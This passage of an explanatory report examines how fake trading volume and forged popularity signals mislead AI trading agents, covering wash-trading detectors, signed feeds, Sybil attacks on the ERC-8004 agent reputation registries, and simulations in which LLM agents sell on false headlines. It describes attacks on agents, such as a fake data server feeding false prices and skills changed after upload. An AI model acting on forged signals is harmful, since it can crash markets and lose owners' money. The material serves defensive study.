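These results are much weaker than they appear. The 93% figure comes from 14 warnings, 13 of which were correct. The reported scores imply 40 test cases, but the data cover only seven tokens, so many cases must come from the same tokens. The model might therefore have learned to recognise particular tokens instead of wash trading. Cao and colleagues also had no reliable labels. They counted tokens of unknown status as not high-risk, and for tokens with little trading they treated the last recorded transaction as the moment of collapse.

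The lack of a warning also did not show that a token was safe, since 8 of the 26 cases the model didn't flag were high-risk. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend using the model to pick out tokens to examine, not as an automatic alarm.

Song and colleagues doubt that trading patterns can give early warning for new memecoins, which have too few trades to analyse. Their model also uses the token's program code, the state of its pool and its social media presence. It can therefore detect, before anyone has bought the token, that the creator can issue unlimited new ones. An agent could also check for this ability, which the creator can't hide by faking volume.

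Tracing funds between wallets could help where trading patterns don't, but the links may appear too late. Gafarov (2026), in *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins*, grouped wallets on a popular memecoin platform by who had funded them. He warns that such links don't prove wash trading, since a shared service can connect unrelated people. He also tested whether a trader could have recognised 19 of these groups from their earlier launches. For nine of them, the evidence was complete only after the group had launched its last token.

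## What data providers and exchanges can authenticate

An exchange can digitally sign its trade data so that an agent can check that a volume figure came from that exchange and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature doesn't prove that the buyers and sellers were independent, so a correctly signed figure could consist entirely of wash trades.

Polymarket's trades settle on a public blockchain, where anyone can check that each one took place. This gives them better provenance than a signed feed would. Sirolly and colleagues still attributed nearly a quarter of the volume to wash trading. They also point out that Polymarket matches orders on its own computers, so the blockchain records completed trades but not standing offers. An agent therefore can't use the blockchain to verify liquidity.

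### Proofs of where a number came from

An exchange signs its data with a private key that only it knows, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one digit has changed. The signed message also needs a time or a serial number, or someone could resend yesterday's busiest hour as today's. In the TradeTrap experiment, a fake data server reported Microsoft shares at $200. An agent that accepted only prices signed by the stock exchange would have rejected that figure. But a signature doesn't show that a trade was genuine. The Canadian exchange Coinsquare faked 840,000 of its own trades, and it could have signed them all with its real key.

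Most websites don't sign their data. TLS, the encryption behind secure web pages, protects data on its way to the reader, but the reader holds the same session keys as the server and could forge a record of the visit afterwards. In a TLS proof (often called zkTLS), a third party takes part in the connection or relays it, so the reader can later prove what the server sent. For example, the proof can show that a website displayed a volume of $1.5 million at a certain time. A wash trader doesn't need to tamper with the website or the proof, because the website is accurately displaying his trades.

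Trusted hardware is a processor with a protected area where even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change a running program. The chip signs a statement identifying the program that produced the output. A program that only adds up trades will include wash trades in the total. An exchange could make better use of the hardware by running a wash trading detector on its private account records and publishing only the result. Outsiders would then know which detector produced the estimate, without seeing any customer's trades. The exchange could still feed the detector false records, such as invented customers.

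Programs on a blockchain can't fetch web pages, so they rely on oracle networks, in which many computers fetch the same figure and the program uses, for example, the median. With 21 computers, ten can report false figures and the median will still fall within the range reported by the other eleven. But if 90% of an exchange's volume is fake, all 21 can correctly report the inflated total that the exchange publishes.

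False volume can also distort an averaged price. According to its *Methodology*, the crypto data site CoinGecko weights each market's price by its volume after removing outliers. If a coin has fewer than three markets, the automatic test removes only prices that have changed more than a hundredfold, although staff can remove others. Suppose 100,000 tokens trade at $1 on one exchange, while a wash trader passes 900,000 between his own accounts at $1.20 on another. The weighted average is $1.18, and a signature on it would be valid.

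### Identity checks, trading rules and fees

Identity checks make fake activity harder to produce because each extra account needs a person with documents. They don't stop two people from colluding, which Sirolly and colleagues note is hard to spot even on regulated exchanges. They also don't stop an exchange from inventing its own trades. They may help most after the fact, when a regulator asks who owned the accounts.

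Blocking an account from trading with itself stops only the simplest wash trades. Nearly all of the wash trading that Sirolly and colleagues detected on Polymarket happened after the exchange introduced such a block. Blocking trades between all accounts with the same owner would be stronger, but an exchange can do this only if it knows who owns each account.

Trading fees set a minimum cost for faking volume as long as the exchange keeps them, but refunds, rebates and reward tokens can return most of the money to the trader faking it. Exchanges could therefore publish the fees they keep after these payments. If an exchange kept only $200 on $1 million of trading, the volume might still be real, but an agent would know that faking it could have cost very little.

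For free actions such as downloads, a registry can require a login, count each account once and limit the rate. Each fake download then costs an attacker about as much as another account. A limit per IP address, like ClawHub's, gives little protection if the attacker can get more addresses cheaply.

### Why counting wallets fails

Many of these measures fail if one person can easily pose as many people. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed how hard this is to prevent among strangers on a network with no trusted authority to vouch for them. Two identities can directly prove that they belong to different parties only by doing together what one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

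Suppose a website tries to count real holders of a token by requiring each wallet to hold $100 of it. If the site checks the wallets on different days, a forger can move the same $100 from one to the next and pass with any number of them. Douceur proved more generally that such tests have to be simultaneous. If the site checks every wallet at once, 3,000 wallets need a total of $300,000 of the token. But someone with 3,000 times the resources of the smallest honest holder can still pass as 3,000 people. A token's issuer often has that much for free because it created the supply.

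Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't keep out fake identities. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, ten colluding members can admit as many fake identities as they like. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members and ten needed to vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can get 100 identities by presenting a different one to each group of ten.

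Douceur concluded that a system without an authority is safe only if three conditions hold, and crypto markets meet none of them. Everyone must have nearly equal resources, all tests must happen at once across the system, and the number of participants who vouch for each identity must exceed the number who are dishonest.

An authority that certified one identity per person would solve the problem in principle. However, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one, and that doing so in practice takes a manual or in-person check. Some systems also depend on an authority implicitly. For example, a counter that treats each internet address as one user relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, and it stops working if addresses become plentiful.

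### Reputation in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard that lets AI agents find and assess each other on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It defines three registries, for agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent checks of their work. Its contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026. A published version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, states that the standard can prove that a registration file belongs to an agent, but not that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

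The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required each agent to authorise a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. This would have kept out hostile strangers, but an agent could also have authorised its owner's other wallets. The contracts now in use don't require authorisation. Anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and operators, and the owner can get around that rule by opening another wallet.

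*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all the feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same original source of funds.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
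| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flagged shares are probably not exact, because customers who withdraw money from the same exchange can also share a source of funds, and a forger can use several sources. Among agents on BNB Smart Chain that also had other feedback, removing the flagged feedback increased the median score by about nine points, so some of it may come from programs that rate agents in bulk rather than from owners promoting their own agents.

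Manipulation is cheap mainly because the registry's summary is a plain average of numbers with almost no limits. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 stops this trick but not ordinary ballot stuffing. To raise an average m from n ratings to a target τ, a forger needs

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

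ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with 20 ratings that average 75 needs 30 more to reach 90, which would cost about eight cents on Base. The median agent needs only one.

Different units add to the confusion. Some users record an agent's revenue in dollars in the same field that others use for a score out of 100. Some ratings labelled "review" are apparently out of 5 and others out of 100.

Little money depends on these scores so far. The median agent on Base that Xiong and colleagues could link to payments had received 70 cents, and they didn't try to establish whether fake ratings had caused losses. But the registries are growing quickly, from about 173,000 agents in May to more than 550,000 by October, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). Those totals are a poor measure of activity, since only 3% to 15% of the agents in the May data, depending on the blockchain, had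 a valid registration file that listed a service.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, limiting each funder's influence, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. Payment proofs would help less than they seem to, because a forger can pay his own agent over x402 and keep the money. Xiong and colleagues also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their feedback. That could be expensive for a forger, but somebody has to judge the disputes.

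Zhang and colleagues propose limiting how much fake identities can take instead of trying to count the real ones. In AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust to certain others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust from buyer to seller can cover it. Suppose honest agents have extended $10 of trust to each of two wallets that a scammer controls. Even if the scammer creates 10,000 more wallets that trust each other without limit, the honest agents can't have more than $20 at risk with him. Each payment ties up part of the trust until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases the tied-up trust, and bad feedback uses it up permanently.

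The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, but the tests used artificial workloads and a network built from past Ethereum transactions, not a working market for agents. The system starts from a set of agents that everyone assumes are honest, so it still needs an authority of the kind Douceur described. A scammer could presumably earn more trust through good work before cheating. Approving a common payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, which is too expensive for the many x402 purchases of a cent or less.

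### How data providers grade exchanges

For years, data sites have looked for a better way to rank exchanges than raw volume. CoinGecko (2019) introduced a Trust Score that combined reported volume with web traffic and open orders near the current price. Coin Metrics (2020), another data provider, also relied partly on web traffic for its "trusted volume". The reasoning was that an exchange with enormous volume and few visitors was probably faking its volume, but programs can generate visits too.

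CoinGecko rebuilt its Trust Score for exchanges in May 2026. *Trust Score Basilisk Update* explains that most trading now happens through apps and automated connections, and that a growing number of exchanges had been "systematically gaming the algorithm". CoinGecko now compares an exchange's volume and open orders with those of exchanges it trusts, and it counts a licence only after finding it in an official register.

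The comparison covers only top coins, so an exchange could report its Bitcoin volume accurately while faking trades in small tokens. CoinGecko still ranks derivatives exchanges by the volume and open interest (the value of contracts not yet closed) that the exchanges themselves report.

Coin Metrics' system is now the Talos Exchange Scorecard. *Talos Exchange Scorecard Methodology* (Ramirez and Suddreth, 2026) describes its tests for fake volume, which include leading digits, trade sizes, the order of purchases and sales, and pairs of nearly identical trades in opposite directions. An exchange with at least a B for data quality counts towards trusted volume. Exchanges are included or excluded as a whole, so one that qualifies presumably contributes its fake trades along with its real ones.

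A single failed test is weak evidence of fake volume. Talos calibrated its leading-digit test on markets it considers genuine. An exchange fails if it fits Benford's law worse than about 80% of those markets or better than 95% of them. The second limit is there because too close a fit may be artificial. About a quarter of those markets would therefore fail. Ramirez and Suddreth accept that false alarms are likely and treat one failure as only a moderate concern.

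An agent also should not treat the overall grade as a measure of real volume. Data quality makes up 15% of the grade for exchanges that trade the coins themselves, and 0% for those that offer only futures. The tests for fake volume use a sample from the most liquid markets, so even a good data quality grade is little evidence that a new memecoin's volume is real.

Other providers judge individual accounts. When the crypto exchange dYdX launched its own blockchain, it paid rewards to traders, and Chaos Labs screened the traders for wash trading. According to Sirolly and colleagues, Chaos Labs looked for groups of linked accounts whose holdings changed abnormally little or abnormally much relative to how much they traded, and people then reviewed the results to reduce false alarms. Refusing rewards for wash trades also removes a reason to make such trades, which a grade on a website can't do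 directly.

### The removal of Aster's volume

On 5 October 2025, The Block's *Aster's token drops 10% after DefiLlama head raises wash trading concerns* reported that the data site DefiLlama had stopped listing perpetual futures volume for Aster, which calls itself a decentralised exchange. Aster's reported volume had reached $100 billion a day, according to Unchained's *DeFiLlama Delists Aster Perp Volume Over Data Integrity Concerns*, and it rose and fell almost exactly in step with volume on Binance, the largest crypto exchange.

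DefiLlama's removal of Aster's trading volume is well documented, but it isn't proof of wash trading. DefiLlama's pseudonymous head, 0xngmi, said that Aster didn't provide data on who was making and filling orders, and that the volume would stay off the site until DefiLlama could check it. He told a reporter that calling all of it fake went too far, according to *Aster’s $100bn perp volume was ‘suspicious’. But was it fake?* in DL News, DefiLlama's sister company. Aster did publish its volume through a data feed, but 0xngmi considered using that feed the same as taking Aster's word for it, so a signature on the feed would not have answered his objection.

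The match between Aster's volume and Binance's is hard to interpret. Someone inventing trades might copy Binance's volume in proportion, but programs that profit from price differences could also produce the match by trading on both exchanges at the same times. Talos expects genuine exchanges to move together and marks down only those that don't, so a forger who copied Binance would pass its correlation test. CoinDesk (2025) reported that Hyperliquid, a competitor of Aster, had a correlation with Binance of only 0.59. Hyperliquid was nevertheless rated "medium" and Aster "low" under one model of wash trading risk. DefiLlama kept Hyperliquid's figures, and 0xngmi named it as an exchange where outsiders can check for wash trading.

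A data provider's decision can also move prices. Aster's token fell about 10%, although the whole market was falling too. It recovered after Binance announced that it would list the token.

### Published and secret filters

If a provider publishes its filter, others can find mistakes in it, but forgers can also read it. x402watch's *Wash Filter Methodology* (2026) gives the exact rules the site uses to sort buyers on x402. The site suspects a seller of running a wash trading group if at least ten wallets paid the seller in the past 30 days, the wallets made similar numbers of payments, and either 80% of them typically paid the same amount or 70% started within the same half hour. The rule flagged one seller with 60 buyers, 88% of whom had started in the same half hour.

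A forger who reads this rule can avoid it by using nine wallets. He can also use 100 wallets and have half make one payment each and half make four, so that the payment counts vary too much to trigger the rule. He can read the other parts of the filter too, though they might still catch him.

Publishing a filter also lets outsiders correct its errors. x402watch flags wallets whose addresses share the same first and last characters, and puts the chance of one such match at about five in a billion billion. But every address begins with "0x", so only five of the matching characters vary, and the chance is about one in a million, which is still low enough to be suspicious.

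A secret filter is harder to evade, but the one Artemis uses for x402 didn't settle whether the surge from 30 new wallets was genuine, so Jun had to investigate it separately. Forgers may also learn to evade a secret filter by making a few hundred fake payments to a quiet service and checking whether the published count of real payments rises. An honest seller whose customers disappear from the count can't find out why. x402watch won't reverse a label that a seller disputes, but it promises to show the seller's objection beside it.

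Secrecy is most useful for exact thresholds, such as the limit of ten wallets, which are easy to get around once known. A provider could keep its current thresholds private but show them to an outside auditor, and publish its general method, old thresholds and error rates. A provider loses little by publishing a test that is expensive to pass even when known, such as a minimum for fees paid after refunds.

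### What a feed for agents should contain

A few feeds already publish supporting details with their numbers. x402station (2026), which sells checks of x402 services to agents, published a machine-readable summary on 3 July 2026 that included its source, the time, a method version and a warning that its flags do not prove wash trading. It flagged only 19 services, but they accounted for 13.4% of all calls reported over 30 days.

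The summary lists all the other 91,562 services under "organic evidence". But 84,782 of the services had only one or two paying customers, which is hardly evidence of real demand. The summary also counts 76,664 services, many of them the same ones, that had received payments but failed x402station's connection tests. Its written rule treats recent payments to such a service as suspicious, so the rule and the count of 19 don't seem to match. A separate category for services it couldn't assess would have been more accurate.

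A better feed would attach six fields to every volume figure. The examples below are invented, for the token in the $5,000 case.

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The market, period and unit, with a signature or the blockchain records needed to check the trades | One pool's address; 24 hours to 12:00 UTC; US dollars |
| Coverage | Which markets and trades the provider saw, and whether it could see accounts | The only known pool; wallets visible, owners unknown |
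| Wash estimate | The reported volume and the part attributed to wash trading, or "not measured" | $1.4 million of $1.5 million |
| Method version | The detector's name, version and date, and whether it has recalculated older figures | Wallet test 2.1, October 2026; older figures not recalculated |
| Uncertainty | A range for the estimate, and how the provider tested the method | $1.1 million to $1.48 million; no confirmed wash trades to test against |
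| Delay | The age of the newest trade and of the estimate, and whether the estimate may change | Trades one minute old; estimate six hours old and provisional |

When data providers haven't measured how much of a market's volume is fake, they must report "not measured" rather than zero. Otherwise, an agent would assume that the volume in Polymarket's three largest markets, where the detector failed, is genuine.

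The range should reflect disagreement between methods as well as random error. Two methods put the real share of volume on the unlicensed exchanges in 2019 at 22% and 84%, so a narrow range around either figure would have been misleading.

The method version lets an agent tell a change in the market from a change in the detector. In July 2026 Talos changed its leading-digit test from comparing exchanges with each other to using fixed limits, so an exchange's result could change even if its trading had not.

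Delay matters most for agents that react quickly. x402watch recalculates its labels once a day, so a burst of fake payments could go unlabelled for up to 24 hours. If an agent traded tokens using a similar feed and was instructed to buy when volume doubled, it would buy long before the labels were updated.

The provider should sign all six fields together with the volume figure, so that nobody can remove the wash estimate and pass on the rest as complete. The tool that fetches the data also has to give the model every field, or the model will still receive only "1,500,000".

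## How agents can discount signals that may be forged

A feed can show an agent how much of a token's volume looks fake, but the agent still has to decide whether to buy and how much. Most defences tested on trading agents, such as the cautious prompts and team layouts in Wang and Saxena's experiments, were designed to counter false text, though at least one system was designed for a market full of fake trades.

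### A copy-trading system that looks for bots

*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for copy trading, in which software repeats the trades of wallets that look successful. The system works on pump.fun, a Solana blockchain platform where anyone can launch a memecoin. Each trade briefly moves the coin's name to the front page, so a manipulator can keep a coin visible by trading it repeatedly.

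Programs that do this are known as bump bots. To find them, the researchers count flips. A flip is a pair of consecutive trades by one wallet, in opposite directions and for the same number of coins. The wallet's score is

F / (ΔP + 1)

where F is the number of flips and ΔP is the net change in the wallet's holding, in coins. A wallet that scores 50 or more counts as a bump bot. If a wallet buys a million coins and sells them again, and does this 30 times, it makes 59 flips and ends up with no coins, so it scores 59.

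This rule is very easy to evade. If the wallet also bought one coin and kept it, its score would drop to 29.5. One trader in the paper's examples paid $661 for about 55 million coins, and at that price, one coin would cost about a thousandth of a cent. The wallet could also sell slightly fewer coins than it bought each time, since unequal trades don't count as flips. The rule that Sirolly and colleagues used on Polymarket is harder to evade because it ignores small leftovers.

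The system also looks for wallets that buy a coin in the same block as its launch, which probably belong to the coin's creator, and for programs that buy within the next five blocks (about two seconds). A language model reads each coin's comments and picks out those that bots seem to have written.

When a wallet buys a coin for the first time, the system predicts whether that position will make money. Three agents running on GPT-4o each answer separately:

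- The wallet agent reads the wallet's record, including its average return, how much its returns vary and how many trades it has made.
- The coin agent reads the results of the bot checks, the comments and the price chart. A chart that climbs too mechanically may mean that the creator is buying gradually through many wallets, which the bot checks can't detect.
- The timing agent reads how long ago the coin launched, what price the wallet paid and how much it bought.

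The researchers wrote worked examples for the agents' prompts. Each agent answers true or false, and its confidence is the probability that the model gave to "true". The final prediction is a weighted average of the three confidences. The researchers started with equal weights, then adjusted them on past data to best separate profitable positions from unprofitable ones.

They tested the system on 6,000 coins. They sorted the wallets' first purchases by date and used the earliest 70% for training, the next 15% for tuning and the last 15% for the test. All the coins were newer than GPT-4o's training data, so the model couldn't have remembered what happened to them. The wallets the system chose earned an average of 14% per coin, but someone who copied them immediately would have earned 3%.

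Copiers earn less than the wallets they copy because they buy and sell after them. Suppose a pool holds $10,000 and 10 million coins, and only a wallet and its copier trade. The wallet buys a million coins for $1,111, and the copier then buys another million for $1,389. If the wallet sells first, it gets $1,389, and the copier then sells for $1,111. Before fees, the wallet has gained 25% and the copier has lost 20%.

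This helps explain why people who copied the choices of XGBoost, a standard statistical model based on decision trees, would have lost money on average. Yet XGBoost was slightly better than the three agents at telling profitable positions from unprofitable ones, as measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random profitable position a higher score than a random unprofitable one. (The agents' AUC was about 0.72, and guessing would score 0.5.) AUC treats a gain of 1% the same as a gain of 100%, but a copier needs gains large enough to cover the cost of buying late.

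Without the coin agent, copiers would have lost about 6% per coin, so its information seems to matter. But that agent also reads comments and charts, and the researchers didn't test the bot checks separately. The 3% return is also for a single copier. In the pool above, a second copier would pay $1,786 for a million coins, so the system might well stop being profitable if many people used it.

Coins with bump bots or comment bots reached higher peak prices than coins without them and took longer to collapse. The bots may have attracted buyers, or their owners may have chosen coins that were already doing well. A higher peak is also of little use to buyers who can't tell when the price has peaked.

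Luo and colleagues want their system to take advantage of such bots where it can. In one of the coin agent's worked examples, a bump bot counts as "weakly supportive", although the paper lists the absence of bump bots as a condition for a good coin. With that example in its prompt, the agent may rate a coin slightly higher because someone is wash trading it. This could be profitable if the agent sells before the other buyers lose interest, but the manipulator has the advantage of knowing when he plans to sell.

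### Limits outside the model

Most published trading agents have weaker protection than this. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and rated each design with a scheme called FARSIGHT. None of the 15 papers describes a system that records where its information came from or requires a second source to confirm it. Eight earned partial credit, mostly for having several agents vote or debate, which filters out ordinary noise better than deliberate falsehoods.

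Seven of the systems have public code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. QuantAgent's code also lacks the risk agent that its paper describes. But none of the seven can place real orders as released, so whoever connects one to a brokerage account could add limits.

Wang and Saxena then simulated what could happen without such controls. They gave three language models a position of 300 shares in a company and an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating it. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

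The researchers then simulated a market in a $100 stock, where hundreds of agents bought and sold at the rates measured earlier. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. Without agents, the false report lowered the price by only 0.1%. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs, and with 300 it fell that far in every run.

They tested three controls. The first freezes new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall in price, without waiting for the model. The second sets hard limits, which cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The third makes agents ignore a headline until a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall in price, in per cent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

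| | False headline | Large sale by someone else | Crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze only | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Hard limits only | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Second source only | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| All three | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The crashes depend partly on the agents acting at about the same time. When the researchers gave each agent its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the false headline in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still caused one in 97%.

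Requiring a second source doesn't help when agents react to prices instead of news. It can also fail if one outlet copies another. When this check failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in 88% of runs.

Some models asked for confirmation even without such a rule. When the researchers replayed two real hoaxes, a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, Luna held its shares in nearly all cases and usually replied that the news needed confirming. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases after the original 2013 tweet, which named Barack Obama, but in 96% when the tweet said "the President" instead. It had apparently memorized the hoax. A new token's volume figure would not be in a model's training data, so memorization would not help the model discount it.

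A hard limit should usually stop an agent from trading rather than make it sell. When the agents had stop-losses that sold their shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales triggered the next. But the simulated market contains traders who buy whenever the price is below $100, so the price recovers. A memecoin's price may not recover if its creator is withdrawing the liquidity pool, and an agent that stops trading could be left holding worthless tokens.

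The freeze and the loss limit would also react too late to false volume, which usually misleads an agent into buying while the price is steady or rising. The position cap is more useful, provided it is a fixed amount and not a percentage of reported volume. US rules require brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. An agent that trades from its own crypto wallet has no broker, so its owner has to program the cap.

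### Adjusting volume for wash trading

The simplest way to discount a volume figure is to subtract whatever a detector flags as wash trading. In a hypothetical market with $1 million of reported volume, 25% is false, which is close to Sirolly and colleagues' estimate for Polymarket. The detector flags 80% of the false volume and, wrongly, 5% of the real volume.

| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
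| Reported | $750,000 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Flagged | $37,500 | $200,000 | $237,500 |
| Remaining | $712,500 | $50,000 | $762,500 |

About 6.6% of the remaining volume is fake. The total is still close to the real volume, only $12,500 too high, because the real volume that the filter wrongly removes mostly offsets the fake volume it misses.

The same filter does much worse in a market where most of the volume is false. It always multiplies the ratio of false to real volume by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. If 90% of the $1 million is false, $275,000 remains after filtering, and 65% of that is false. An agent that sets its orders at 1% of volume would then spend $2,750, compared with $10,000 without the filter and $1,000 if it counted only the real volume.

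An agent that knew the filter's error rates could correct for them. If the filter flags an amount W out of a total V, catches a share c of the false volume and wrongly flags a share r of the real volume, the false volume is

(W − rV) / (c − r)

In the 90% market, the filter flags $725,000. The formula gives (725,000 − 50,000) / 0.75 = $900,000, which is exactly right.

Nobody knows these rates for real markets, and they probably differ between markets. If the filter flagged 15% of real volume, an agent that assumed 5% would estimate about $133,000 of fake volume in a market that had none. An error of that size is plausible. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that caught all 2,400 disguised spoofing attempts in one simulated test but also flagged 15% of a large, honest market maker's sessions.

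An agent should size its orders using the lowest plausible estimate of real volume. If a data provider estimates that between $1.1 million and $1.48 million of a $1.5 million total is fake, the real volume could be as low as $20,000, and an order for 1% of that would be $200. If the provider hasn't measured wash trading at all, the agent shouldn't place a larger order because reported volume is high.

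### Counting each piece of evidence once

Other signs of popularity can support a volume figure, but only if the same forger didn't produce them. One wash trader can raise the volume, the number of trades and the number of traders together, and get the token into rankings and news articles. An agent should therefore count all of these as one piece of evidence. Figures from a second data provider belong to that same piece of evidence if they come from the same exchange.

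Counting sources is a weak test if anyone can create more of them. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation system can withstand Sybil identities, which are fake identities controlled by one attacker. A symmetric system judges participants only by how they are connected to each other, so it gives no special position to anyone already trusted. Some asymmetric systems can withstand Sybil identities. An agent's owner would therefore do better to name a few trusted sources in advance than to let the agent count all the sources it finds.

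An agent probably gains little by asking another language model to check the same figure. Wang and Saxena cite a study of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Evidence that takes a different kind of effort to fake is more useful. On Polymarket, one example is open interest, the number of shares that people currently hold. Sirolly and colleagues found that a high ratio of volume to peak open interest was strongly associated with wash trading. Two wallets can raise the volume as often as they like by selling the same shares back and forth. To raise open interest, they would have to leave more money in the market. This isn't very expensive, because they could get the money back later, but they couldn't use it for other wash trades in the meantime. Honest day traders also produce a high ratio, so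 an agent should compare a market's ratio with the ratio in similar markets.

### Sizing an order from a simulated exit

An agent can decide how much to buy by calculating how much money it would get back by selling, without relying on volume. This is fairly easy on an automated market maker, because the reserves are public and the formula is known. Pump.fun uses a version of the constant-product formula.

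In this calculation, the agent has to assume that other people sell first. If an agent tests a pool by buying from it and immediately selling back, the sale reverses the purchase and the agent loses only the fees. That test would have revealed almost no problem in the $5,000 case.

Suppose a pool holds x dollars and y tokens. The agent buys t tokens, other holders sell s tokens, and then the agent sells. Before fees, it receives

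xy/(y − t + s) − xy/(y + s)

dollars. With the figures from the $5,000 case (x = 20,000, y = 20 million, and t and s both 4 million), this gives about $3,330, as before.

The agent could set s to the amount the largest holder might sell. If the creator's wallets held 10 million tokens and he sold them all, the agent would get back only about $2,050 of its $5,000. The creator's sale alone more than halves the price, so a smaller order would lose nearly the same percentage but far fewer dollars. If the owner is willing to lose $100 in this situation, the agent can spend about $180.

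It is often unclear which wallets belong to the creator. In *ManiScope*, Wen, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets investors change which wallets count as one holder, since the right grouping is uncertain and depends on the question. An agent could run the calculation with several groupings and use the worst result.

If the creator can withdraw the pool's liquidity, the agent should assume that he will and spend only what its owner can afford to lose. Simulating the sale would also reveal fees that the token itself charges, such as the 3% advertised for NexFundAI.

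On an order book, the agent can add up the standing offers to buy, but some of them may be spoofs. It could check the offers at several random times and use the lowest total. A spoofer would then have to leave his orders in place for long periods, during which other traders could sell to him.

### A cap tied to the cost of forgery

The cost of faking a signal suggests another limit. This is a derived rule, which follows from the earlier cost model, and nobody appears to have tested it. Let C be the least that a forger could have paid to produce the signal, E the total amount that all the buyers who rely on it put at risk, and g the share of E that he can take. The forgery loses money if gE is less than C, so the buyers should keep their total exposure below

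E = C/g

A cautious agent would assume that the forger can take everything, so g = 1 and the cap equals C. If a token has $1.5 million of volume on an exchange that charges each side 0.1%, C is $3,000. If 100 similar agents might buy the token, each should risk no more than $30. If the token trades only in a pool that its creator owns, the creator gets most of the fees back, so C and the cap are both close to zero.

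The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The forger wants only money, and earns it only from buyers who rely on the signal. An airdrop or an exchange listing could make the forgery worthwhile even if those buyers lost nothing.
- C is the cost after refunds, rebates and any fees that the forger pays to himself.
- The agent knows roughly how many other buyers rely on the signal, including those who will see it later.

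The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy because an agent can rarely see how many others are reading the same number. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying signals to ignore than for setting exact limits. Download counts, for example, often cost nothing to fake, so a high count shouldn't increase the amount an agent is willing to risk, though it might still be a reason to look at a product.

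Resnick and Sami used a similar idea for recommendation websites. Their Influence Limiter, described in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems* (2008), limits the net damage that raters can do overall, though some false ratings may still do harm. Raters gain influence if their ratings prove informative.

This protection also makes the system ignore some honest ratings. According to a summary by IGERT, a US graduate training programme, Resnick and Sami proved that any recommender that can withstand n fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater. An agent that protects itself against false popularity will similarly miss some products that really are popular.

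### New assets

These rules penalize legitimate new tokens most, because they have little history, few holders and often only one market maker, and so look much like forgeries. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Friedman and Resnick on the same problem online. Where people can easily replace their identities, others have to distrust all newcomers, which is inefficient because many newcomers are honest.

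Wrongly rejecting a token may cost the agent little. Suppose a $1,000 purchase gains $100 if the token is sound and loses $800 if it is bad. The agent should buy only if the chance that the token is sound exceeds about 89%. In the earlier example of 1,000 new tokens, a busy token had only a 60% chance of being sound even when nobody faked volume. An agent with no other evidence should therefore have rejected all 200 busy tokens, including the 120 sound ones. The issuers of those 120 bear most of the cost, and some might start faking volume to try to pass stricter filters.

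An agent can make fewer such mistakes by starting with a small purchase and buying more as the token builds a record. But a patient forger can behave well at first, like the attackers on skills.sh who uploaded harmless skills and changed them later. The agent therefore still needs to cap its total exposure.

### Slow labels

Detectors often need more time than an agent has, and some data providers update their labels only once a day. An agent could count new volume as zero until a detector has processed it. A burst of wash trading in the morning would then not affect the size of an order that afternoon.

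Waiting can also make forgery more expensive. If an agent requires $1 million of volume every day for a week, and the exchange charges each side 0.1%, the forger has to pay $14,000 instead of the $2,000 he would pay for a single day. Without fees, the six extra days cost him very little. The agent may miss a real price rise while it waits, and a strategy that depends on reacting to volume within minutes can't wait.

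Old figures can also mislead an agent. If trading has since dropped sharply, yesterday's volume will overstate current activity, so the agent should use today's figure when it is lower.

### Forgers who adapt

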